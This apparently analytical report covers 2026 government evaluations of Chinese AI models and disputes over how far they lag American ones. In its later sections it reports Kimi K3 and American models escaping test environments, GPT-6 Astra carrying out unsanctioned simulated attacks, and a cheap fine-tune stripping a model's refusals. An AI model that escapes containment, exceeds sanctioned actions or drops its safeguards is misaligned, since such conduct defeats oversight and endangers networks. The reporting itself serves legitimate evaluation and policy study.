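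CAISI did not state how fast the American frontier's score was rising, but its comparison of V4 with GPT-5 allows a rough estimate. It found that the two perform similarly, and OpenAI released GPT-5 eight and a half months before V4 came out. If GPT-5 would also score about 800, the American frontier rose by roughly 460 points in that time, or 54 points a month. V4's margin of error, 28 points either way, would then shift the lag by only about half a month. The choice of tests matters much more, and CAISI gave no error range for its eight-month estimate.

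The eight-month figure is the age of the American models that V4 resembles, which may differ from the time a Chinese developer will need to match GPT-5.5. *US vs China frontier model Elo over time*, tomwong001's personal notes on what appears to be CAISI's chart, puts DeepSeek's R1 at about 150 points in January 2025 and V4 at about 800. That is a rise of about 43 points a month, and at this pace a Chinese model would reach 1260 points ten or eleven months after V4.

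A lag measured in months can also change while the gap in ability stays the same. On Epoch AI's index of model ability, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 a year for non-reasoning models. A gap of 8 points equals about seven months at the faster rate and 16 at the slower one. A country could therefore appear to catch up by several months only because the leader had sped up.

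### Where the gap comes from

CAISI published these scores, as percentages:

| Benchmark | Subject | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Software | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| PortBench | Software | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| FrontierScience | Science | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Science | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
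| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | Abstract reasoning | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 | Mathematics | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| PUMaC 2024 | Mathematics | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| SMT 2025 | Mathematics | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |

V4 is within seven points of GPT-5.5 on the six public tests of software repair, science and mathematics. It is 33 to 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, which account for most of the eight-month lag.

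CAISI's weighting gives the three benchmarks with the largest gaps half the total weight among these nine. CAISI counted each of the five subjects equally, and each benchmark equally within its subject. Hacking and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each in the table, so each of those benchmarks gets a fifth of the weight, while each mathematics test gets a fifteenth. A simple average over the nine puts V4 about 14 points behind GPT-5.5, and an average weighted by subject puts it 20 points behind. CAISI's fit is more complicated than either average, but the weights also increase the gap in that fit.

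Equal weighting by subject is still reasonable. Without it, a tester could make mathematics count for more just by adding another competition. The mathematics tests also barely distinguish these models, because every model scores at least 90% and even a much better one could score only slightly higher.

The hacking score is less solid than the others because it rests on a single, partly estimated benchmark result. CAISI built the benchmark, CTF-Archive-Diamond, from 285 difficult challenges on a platform developed by Arizona State University, but tested V4 on only some of them and used the statistical model to estimate its results on the rest.

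### Why held-out tests are harder to check

CAISI describes two of the benchmarks as held-out. One is PortBench, which CAISI built and in which a model has to rewrite a command-line program in another programming language. The other is the semi-private part of the ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, which a few outside parties may have seen.

Training on a public test's answers can raise a score considerably. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions unaided, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the whole test. It will get all of that quarter right and 60% of the remainder, for a score of 70%. On a private test of the same difficulty, it would score 60%.

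However, outsiders cannot check unpublished questions for mistakes. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites a review of nine widely used benchmarks that found invalid questions at rates from 2% to 42%. CAISI planned to publish a detailed description of PortBench, but its evaluation included only a short summary. Critics could not tell from the summary whether the choice of programs or languages favoured some models.

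The ARC-AGI-2 result is easier to check because the foundation behind the benchmark also scores models. It gave Opus 4.6 about 69% and GPT-5.5 85%, according to a commenter on *How far behind are open models*, an analysis posted on LessWrong. CAISI's scores for both models are about six points lower. Unlike the foundation, CAISI averages scores across tasks, but the gap between the two models is 16 points either way.

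Private test questions are also more exposed when testers evaluate closed American models. Testers can run an open-weight model on machines they control, as CAISI did with V4, so DeepSeek never needs to see the questions. To test a closed model, they usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers. *How far behind are open models* identifies this kind of exposure as a possible bias in ARC-AGI scores that would make the gap look too large.

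V4's low scores on private tests may not mean that DeepSeek trained on the public ones, because GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, showed a similar drop. It scored 73% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on the private PortBench, while V4 scored 74% and 44%. The two also tied on the hacking test. OpenAI may have trained on public questions too, but a simpler explanation is that PortBench is harder and better separates strong models from weaker ones.

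### DeepSeek's own scores

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), presents the model more favourably. It reports that V4 beat Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and had a higher rating in programming contests than OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On SWE-Bench Verified, V4 scored 80.6%, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6.

DeepSeek also included tests on which V4 did badly. On Apex, a set of very hard mathematics problems, V4 scored 38.3%, well behind GPT-5.4 (54.1%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (60.9%). It also trailed all three American models on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

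CAISI read DeepSeek's data as showing that V4 was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. It contrasted this with its own finding that V4 resembled the eight-month-old GPT-5. The comparison makes DeepSeek look more boastful than it was, because DeepSeek had not claimed to be only two months behind. *DeepSeek-V4* puts the model slightly below GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in reasoning, and infers a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, V4 only approached Opus 4.5, which was five months old.

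Two benchmarks appear in both DeepSeek's and CAISI's results. On GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI used to check that it was running V4 properly, DeepSeek reported 90.1% and CAISI measured 90%. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 74% for V4, almost seven points less than DeepSeek had reported. Opus 4.6 scored only about two points lower in CAISI's results than in DeepSeek's, so a near tie between the two models became a five-point lead for the American one.

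As in 2025, CAISI said the likely cause was differences in set-up. It gave every model the same agent and token budget, while DeepSeek used an agent it had built.

CAISI says it committed to its overall suite of tests in advance and did not select benchmarks based on the results. If so, it could not have run more tests on V4 and reported only the nine least favorable. DeepSeek makes no similar statement about its own choice of tests. But CAISI gave no date for the commitment, and outsiders could have confirmed it if CAISI had published the list beforehand.

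Committing to benchmarks in advance also does not stop a tester from choosing subjects in which earlier Chinese models were weak. CAISI had already tested several of those models, and the three benchmarks with the largest gaps were not among the scores it published in December 2025. It may have added them because models were getting close to full marks on some of the older tests. Nothing suggests that CAISI chose the new benchmarks to make China look bad, but its commitment covers only the period after it fixed the suite.

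CAISI chose benchmarks more selectively for its chart than for its calculation. The chart shows DeepSeek's benchmarks beside some of CAISI's, which the caption describes as those "on which DeepSeek V4 lags behind U.S. models". DeepSeek's report also omits the four benchmarks on which V4 beat Opus 4.6, and including them would have made CAISI's chart less one-sided.

### A cost result in DeepSeek's favour

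For the cost comparison, CAISI excluded American models that did significantly worse than V4 on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It scored 749 for ability, close enough to V4's 800 that the margins of error overlap.

V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of the seven benchmarks that CAISI could compare. Its cost ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher, counting only tasks that both models solved. CAISI left out PortBench because its method could not yet handle partial scores, and ARC-AGI-2 because of technical problems with GPT-5.4 mini.

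The result varies because the two companies charge for different things:

| Price per million tokens | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|
| New input | $1.74 | $0.75 |
| Repeated (cached) input | $0.0145 | $0.075 |
| Output | $3.48 | $4.50 |

Long agent jobs favour V4 because the agent rereads the same material many times. For example, a job with a million cached tokens, 50,000 new tokens and 20,000 output tokens would cost about 17 cents with V4 and 20 cents with GPT-5.4 mini. But a short job with 50,000 new tokens and 5,000 output tokens would cost about 10 cents with V4 and 6 cents with GPT-5.4 mini.

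The filter also made the comparison hard for V4 to win, because it left the most cost-competitive American model. UK AISI compared V4 with Opus 4.5, which did about as well on short hacking tasks. AISI reported that, on tasks both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4 cost $0.28. At those prices, one run of Opus 4.5 costs as much as about 45 runs of V4. A cheap model that lags by several months may be the better tool for work in which failures do little harm and success is easy to recognise, including some kinds of hacking.

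The cost finding is evidence against the view that CAISI publishes only results that favor American companies. In 2025, CAISI found DeepSeek's V3.1 more expensive than a comparable American model, and the Commerce Department promoted that evaluation as proof of American dominance. When a similar comparison favored DeepSeek, CAISI listed it among its three key findings, although it could have justified dropping the comparison because only one American model remained and two benchmarks were missing. The evidence is only moderately strong, because DeepSeek's low prices were already public and CAISI would have gained little by omitting the result.

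### Kimi K2 Thinking

CAISI had also evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on November 6, 2025. The results, which NIST published in December, don't include a lag in months. Such a figure would have hidden that Kimi was level with the American frontier in mathematics but well behind it in hacking. Kimi scored 93.1% on the SMT mathematics test, the highest score in the table and slightly above GPT-5's 91.8%. On the hacking benchmark Cybench, it scored 40%, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5, which was three months older.

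NIST called Kimi the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release but "only a modest improvement" on V3.1. That description fits software repair, where the score rose from 54.8% to 56.2%, and Cybench, where the score did not change. On the other hacking benchmark, CVE-Bench, Kimi solved 38% more tasks than V3.1. The average improvement across the two hacking benchmarks was 18%. In September, CAISI had presented an American lead of "over 20%" as a main finding.

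But the December evaluation was hardly propaganda. NIST wrote that Kimi's release showed growing depth in China's AI sector, and reported that the model agreed with only 7% of party talking points in English, though with 26% in Chinese. NIST also found that few people were using the model. Comparing downloads from Hugging Face in each model's first month, Kimi had a tenth as many as DeepSeek's R1 and less than a twentieth as many as OpenAI's gpt-oss.

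### Other estimates of the lag

Epoch AI, UK AISI and the LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks have made their own estimates of the lag. Some compare countries and others compare open-weight models with closed ones, but the two gaps are similar because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed.

| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
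| CAISI | Best public American and Chinese models | About 8 |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | V4 and the frontier, in reasoning | 3 to 6 |
| Epoch AI | American and Chinese models, average since 2023 | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Closed and open models, January to May 2026 | 4 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Closed and open models, public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| *How far behind are open models* | Closed and open models, private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
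| AISI | V4 and closed models, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI | V4 and closed models, long simulated attack | More than 7 |

The split between public and private benchmarks accounts for much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's estimate is close to the lag on public benchmarks, and CAISI's is at the low end of the range for private ones. *How far behind are open models* sets a series of score thresholds on each benchmark and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several thresholds in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 passed them in January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months.

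This method can give a shorter lag when applied to one of CAISI's own private tests. A reader calculated in the comments that V4's score on ARC-AGI-2 would pass the highest thresholds about five months after American models did, and an author agreed that this sounded right. But the authors were reluctant to use the score because CAISI had tested V4 under different conditions from the other models.

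The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when one model has caught up with another. Epoch AI recalculated its index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted an open model as having plausibly caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Under this generous rule, the average lag was four months. When Epoch AI instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the average lag was six months. V4 had no score on the index yet, so neither figure includes it.

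scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes a related choice. Few models have exactly equal scores, so an analyst can measure from the next American model above the Chinese one, from the next one below, or between fitted trend lines. scaling01 prefers trend lines, as CAISI does, but they can hide a sudden change of pace. The choice of index can matter even more. It roughly doubled scaling01's trend estimate for a later Chinese model, Kimi K3.

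UK AISI's results are the best outside check on CAISI's hacking score, and they are somewhat more favorable to V4. On 70 short tasks, V4 did about as well as Opus 4.5. AISI gave it five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, while CAISI allowed a million weighted tokens. More than half of AISI's tasks were at its two easiest levels, whereas CAISI used only difficult ones. On "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier in hacking. AISI treats this as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations. Still, both institutes found V4 further behind on harder tasks.

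The sources also disagree about whether the gap is growing. After testing V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, AISI found that open models' lag in hacking had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page put this lag at 6 to 7 months. But *How far behind are open models* found that the gap had grown on both public and private benchmarks since R1 came out in January 2025. These findings are compatible if open models are catching up in hacking and falling behind elsewhere. The newsletter Interconnects predicts that open models will struggle in fields such as law, accounting and healthcare, where training data is more private than computer code.

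Stanford HAI gave the most optimistic estimate for China, writing that the performance gap with the United States had "effectively closed". It based this on Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. In March 2026, before V4 came out, the best American model scored 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 2.7%.

The percentage means little, because the zero point of such a scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000 points to every model's score would cut the lead to 1.6% without changing any votes. The 39-point difference is more informative. On the usual chess scale, it means voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. That lead is small, but voters mostly judge answers to their own questions, which two models can both answer well even if only one can break into a network. Stanford HAI also warns that a high Arena ranking may partly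 reflect adaptation to the site.

Eight months therefore seems a fair estimate of the lag for difficult work on tests that models have not seen, but too long for much of what people ask a chatbot. It may understate the lag behind what American companies can build, because CAISI's trend covers only publicly released models and so leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced 17 days before V4 appeared.

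## Kimi K3 and the order to stop publishing evaluations, 2026

In June 2026 the White House told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations. The last model CAISI had publicly assessed was DeepSeek V4. In July it released assessments of two more Chinese models anyway, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the second, on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, as new evidence that America was ahead. The suspicion that the government hides results on American models and publishes results on Chinese ones is partly justified.

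### The executive order and the halt

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a classified process for testing how well AI models can hack. Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to develop the tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". They had to consult several other offices, including the Commerce Department acting through NIST, but the order does not mention CAISI. The agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but the order does not provide for releasing them to the public.

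The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered and could give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Trump specified that this section did not authorize a licensing requirement.

On June 9, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had directed CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the order. One of those officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which relays the Journal's account. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the instruction to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models and working with other agencies. Some officials complained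 that the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

Neither the White House nor CAISI answered Gizmodo's questions, so it is unclear whether the pause covered every model or only the American ones that companies share with the government before release.

The first public objection from Congress came on June 30 from Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, who asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, to let CAISI publish again "to the extent possible". *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) reproduces the letter, in which Budd argued that open findings help outside researchers and benchmark developers. His case for openness also relied partly on its value in competing with China. He praised CAISI for showing publicly how Chinese models compare with American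 ones, and cited its work on DeepSeek's security flaws as help for businesses that want to avoid unsafe Chinese products. The letter contains no example of an American model whose flaws the public needed to know about.

CAISI published again 17 days later, though nothing shows that the letter was the reason. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8 and released on July 17, evaluates an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in mid-June. CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar in hacking to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Those comparisons put GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and four months in hacking, while CAISI had estimated the Chinese lag at eight months in May. The two estimates use different methods, but a reader of both would probably conclude that China was catching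 up. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2 might resist hijacking and jailbreaking better than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, and NIST included this finding in its summary.

### What the institutes measured

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish its weights by July 27. A day after the release, Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). On July 23, the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which covers only hacking.

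They used two main tests. ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, gives a model a known flaw in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. The benchmark contains 41 flaws, all found after 2023. The early stages include reaching the faulty code and making it crash. Later stages require the model to read and write memory at will and take control of what the program does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which means the attacker can run any program on the target.

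The second test was "The Last Ones", the simulated attack on a company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to complete.

| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached on "The Last Ones", out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |

The figures for the leading American models are averages. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports the 76% figure, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports GLM-5.2's zero.

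Kimi K3 earned its 32% through credit for partial progress and never reached the last stage. The score is easy to misread as meaning that the model built a third of the attacks.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. Its average of 17 steps is close to the 16 that UK AISI had reported for Opus 4.6 in April. If the two tests were comparable, Kimi K3 performed about as well as the best generally available Anthropic model had five months earlier. This comparison is more favorable to Kimi K3 than 17 against 28.5, and it is consistent with UK AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail in hacking by four to seven months.

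The institutes also reported that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks during the tests. They gave no refusal rate, so it is unclear whether the model never refused or sometimes refused and then complied.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The gap at the last stage of ExploitBench is too large to be luck. A model that fails all 41 tasks could have a true success rate of up to about 7%, far below 20 out of 41 (about 49%). The result on "The Last Ones" is much less precise, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%.

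The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of overall hacking ability, using a method like the one CAISI had applied to V4. They based its position on ExploitBench alone, whereas every other model's position came from a larger number of tasks in several areas of hacking. They gave Kimi K3 a wider margin of error, but a margin calculated from one benchmark cannot show whether the model performs similarly in other areas of hacking.

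Exploit development might be Kimi K3's weak spot because of distillation. Kratsios had accused Moonshot of training the model on the output of Anthropic's Fable. The Decoder points out that Fable's filters block advanced hacking requests, so its output would contain little exploit development to learn from. If this explanation is right, Kimi K3's position on the chart understates its general hacking ability. The theory is speculative and cannot be tested with the joint assessment, because the institutes did not compare Kimi K3's hacking with its other skills.

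In April, CAISI tested V4 on nine benchmarks in five subjects. For Kimi K3, the institutes said the way the model was hosted limited them to a selective set of hacking tests. Its weights were not yet public, so the institutes probably could not run it on their own machines as CAISI had done with V4. They updated the page on August 12, after the weights were due, but the main figures match those Shen reported on July 24.

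The American models also had an advantage in the tests because the institutes switched off their safeguards. That is the right way to measure ability, but most users get versions with the safeguards on, so an ordinary customer who asked one to attack a network would probably get much less help than the scores suggest.

Shen noted that the institutes did not name the leading American models. In its V4 report, CAISI had named GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 and listed their scores. Without names in the Kimi K3 comparison, outsiders could not check the American average against other tests of the same models, or tell whether it included models the public could not buy.

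### Two messages from one assessment

Lutnick posted that CAISI's report showed that Kimi K3 "remains behind America's leading frontier AI models", and that the United States continued to lead in frontier AI. The statement about Kimi K3 is true of hacking, the only ability the institutes measured, but Lutnick did not say that it applied only to hacking. The omission matters because an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, had matched the American frontier in mathematics while far behind it in hacking. He also called the report CAISI's and did not mention the British, although their involvement was the best reason for a sceptic to believe it.

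UK AISI made a more careful claim, writing in a one-sentence summary on its blog that Kimi K3 "trails leading US frontier closed weight models on cyber capability". This is also good news for Washington, but it covers only hacking and compares Kimi K3 only with closed models. According to The Decoder, UK AISI also warned that the growing hacking ability of open models creates "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". The risk is irreversible because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them.

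Others presented the same results as a warning. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one successful attempt. The Decoder reported both the wide gap and the safeguards' lack of resistance. Shen, however, wrote that the results challenged Washington's "brewing anxiety" about Chinese open models.

The two messages concern different questions. Lutnick's is about which country's companies can build the more capable model. A hospital's security team has more reason to care about which models an attacker can use against it, and the best American models matter less to that team if their safeguards hold. A model that anyone can run and that does not refuse may be more useful to an attacker, even if it scores less than half as high.

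A low success rate is also less reassuring when attempts are cheap. If Kimi K3's true rate on "The Last Ones" were 10% and each attempt were independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − 0.9<sup>n</sup>,

which is 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22. But the simulation has no defenders. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone, and the attacker would not get 21 more. The institutes limited their claim to small, weakly defended systems, as UK AISI had with Mythos Preview.

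"Capable and unguarded" is therefore a fair description of Kimi K3, but the assessment does not support a comparison with American safeguards because the institutes did not report what the American models would have done with their protections on. Other tests suggest that those models would have refused more, but the Kimi K3 results do not show how much more.

### The missing censorship results

On August 13, Representative Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick. He cited a press report that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna pointed out that the AI Action Plan had specifically asked for such work, and asked Lutnick to say by September 1 whether CAISI would include it in tests of future Chinese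 models.

The complaint has merit. CAISI published party-narrative scores for DeepSeek in September 2025 and for Kimi K2 Thinking that December, but the reports on V4 and Kimi K3 have none. However, the V4 report came out in May, so the June instruction cannot have started the omission.

The omission is also hard to explain as propaganda. Evidence that a Chinese model repeats party claims is among the most useful an American official could cite against Chinese AI, so an agency that chose its tests to embarrass China would have kept this one. CAISI may have had too few people to run every test, or may have put hacking first after Mythos.

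Khanna also used the safeguard finding, asking Lutnick how the department would respond to it. The letter pairs it with a report that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment onto the open internet in August. The escape was serious, but American models had done much the same, including Mythos 5 in UK AISI's hacking exercise, so it is weak evidence of which country's models are more dangerous.

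### How many evaluations the public has seen

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by the time it signed its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Some were of advanced models that had not yet been released.

CAISI and its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, appear to have published seven assessments devoted to particular developers' new models:

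| Model | Country | Published | With the UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, upgraded | US | November 2024 | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | US | December 2024 | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | China | September 2025 | No |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | China | December 2025 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | May 2026 | No |
| GLM-5.2 | China | July 2026 | No |
| Kimi K3 | China | July 2026 | Yes |

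The count excludes research posts about testing methods, some of which used American models, and the American scores that CAISI included for comparison in its reports on Chinese models. The institute published both of its reports on American models before it changed its name in June 2025. Since then, it has published five reports on Chinese models and none on American ones.

NIST seems to have used "such evaluations" to mean those made possible by agreements with developers, and the agreements it announced or mentioned were with American companies. The 40 would then not include evaluations of DeepSeek's and Moonshot's models, so the five reports on Chinese models would not count toward the published share. That share is two reports out of more than 40 evaluations, or less than 5%, and it is zero if the 40 do not include the predecessor's work.

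CAISI has not said how many Chinese models it has tested, so nobody outside the government can calculate the matching fraction for China. CAISI probably publishes evaluations of a much larger share of Chinese models.

### Closer to the White House

The halt was one of several changes that brought CAISI under closer White House control. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April, four days after Burns became head of CAISI, and attributes the decision partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Burns' successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*), a few days before the Kimi K3 assessment came out. NIST's director has since been acting head of CAISI.

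Transformer also reports that CAISI had little influence on the June export-control order. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the order, but the results apparently mattered less than the views of the president's advisers. OpenAI's and Anthropic's system cards for their mid-2026 models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found. Companies choose what goes into their cards, so this is an imperfect measure of the two institutes' work.

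In late September, Trump announced that he would officially rename AI "superintelligence" and backed industry self-regulation, according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI ‘superintelligence’* (2026). By October 12, "Super Intelligence" had replaced "AI" in CAISI's name. That day, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Another official said Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help run CAISI, which would put the invitation around April, well before the halt.

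Both men have other interests in what CAISI publishes. Kratsios publicly accused Moonshot of copying an American model, and now helps oversee the institute that evaluates Moonshot's models. Cairncross helped order the halt, and his office also controls papers on the testing framework that Trump ordered in June. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the office had declined to give key documents to the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project, despite a September agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit. Developers' customers and competitors abroad do not know how the government decides which models need early review, though the developers themselves may.

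On November 8, the Associated Press reported that officials had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). According to the story, critics feared that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more attention and the money it needs. CAISI's regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

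The Associated Press also wrote that CAISI had stopped publishing its research and that Congress began asking why in August. But Budd had already asked in June, and CAISI published two assessments in July. The story is still right about the longer trend, because CAISI seems to have published no model assessments since then.

Leaving CAISI entirely to Commerce would not make it neutral either. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving it to another department, because Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with testing products for danger. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would write CAISI's role into law, making it harder for an administration to sideline, but would not by itself require CAISI to publish.

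### Was the disclosure selective?

CAISI has plainly chosen which evaluations to publish based on the developer's country. It is harder to establish whether it has also chosen based on the results, publishing those favorable to American companies and withholding the rest.

There are ordinary reasons for treating the two countries' models differently. The Action Plan asked CAISI to publish on Chinese models. Under voluntary agreements, American companies often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards before release, and they could stop cooperating if it published embarrassing results. CAISI can usually download a Chinese model without asking anyone. A detailed account of what an unreleased American model can do might also help an adversary, while a report on a public Chinese model reveals less new information. These reasons would lead to almost the same list of publications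 as a deliberate effort to promote American AI, so the list does not show which explanation is correct.

Like CAISI, UK AISI depends on developers for early access, but it has published evaluations of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 by name. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models. An institute that relies on voluntary access can therefore still publish unfavorable results about an American product. CAISI's agreements with developers may restrict publication more, but the US government negotiated them.

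The security argument is also hard to reconcile with the release of the Kimi K3 results. Four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the weights, the institutes announced that the model could complete a network attack and that its safeguards had not prevented the attack. If publishing hacking results helps criminals, this report was riskier than one about a closed model, whose developer can still add filters and ban users. Officials could reasonably answer that defenders needed the warning and that criminals would soon have found out for themselves, but the same answer would justify publishing much of what CAISI knows about American models already on sale.

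British involvement makes Kimi K3 a weak example of selective disclosure. UK AISI had its own reasons to test the strongest open-weight model in the world, gains nothing from American dominance, and could presumably have published without CAISI. Its participation makes the figures more credible but doesn't explain why CAISI was allowed to take part while its own reports on American models stayed private.

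The GLM-5.2 report is the better test, because CAISI published it alone and during the halt. Its finding of a four-month lag in hacking was unwelcome to anyone who wanted to say that China was far behind, and CAISI released it the day after Kimi K3 had alarmed Washington. An office that released only comparisons flattering to American models would have had good reason to withhold it. Together with the V4 cost comparison, which favoured DeepSeek, the report is fairly good evidence that CAISI does not suppress individual results because they make Chinese models look good.

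By comparison, the public has almost no evidence to examine on American models. One CAISI finding became public during the halt, when Anthropic announced that CAISI had praised Fable 5's safeguards. The praise may well be deserved, but this arrangement lets developers announce good results from the government's testers and keep quiet about bad ones, pointing out that CAISI does not publish.

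## How evaluations of Chinese models enter arguments about an AI race

CAISI has published five reports on Chinese models since September 2025 and none on American models, so politicians who want to cite a government evaluation of an AI model have mostly Chinese models to choose from. These results now appear in congressional letters, think-tank studies and arguments about how fast the United States should move. The most ambitious example is a 50-page report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models, which two House committees published on November 20, 2026.

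### The House report

The committees' Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, opened their investigation in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. In the letter to Anysphere, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *Chairmen Moolenaar, Garbarino Announce Joint Investigation into Airbnb, Anysphere* (2026), they cited "federal testing" that had found Chinese models echoing party narratives at rates "far exceeding" those of American ones. They presumably meant CAISI's tests, in which the gap was large in Chinese but, for some models, small in English. The result has little bearing on a tool for writing code, but the chairmen used it to argue that American software might come to depend on models shaped by Beijing's goals.

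According to the November report's foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, and a summary in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the report cites more evaluations. The table pairs each result with the recommendation it most directly supports.

| Result cited | Claim | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| NIST: the newest model from Zhipu (also called Z.ai) is the best open-weight model yet at hacking | Chinese models no longer trail safely in cybersecurity | Evaluate Chinese models systematically |
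| An American developer: the same model builds complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview | As above | Bar Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk infrastructure |
| About $4,400 of work cut that model's refusals from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% | Published weights put hacking ability in anyone's hands | Share threat information and strengthen defences |
| The top American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones | American companies lack a competitive alternative | Build an American open-weight model |
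| Some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive topics | Ordinary tests may miss such differences | Require companies to record which models their products contain |

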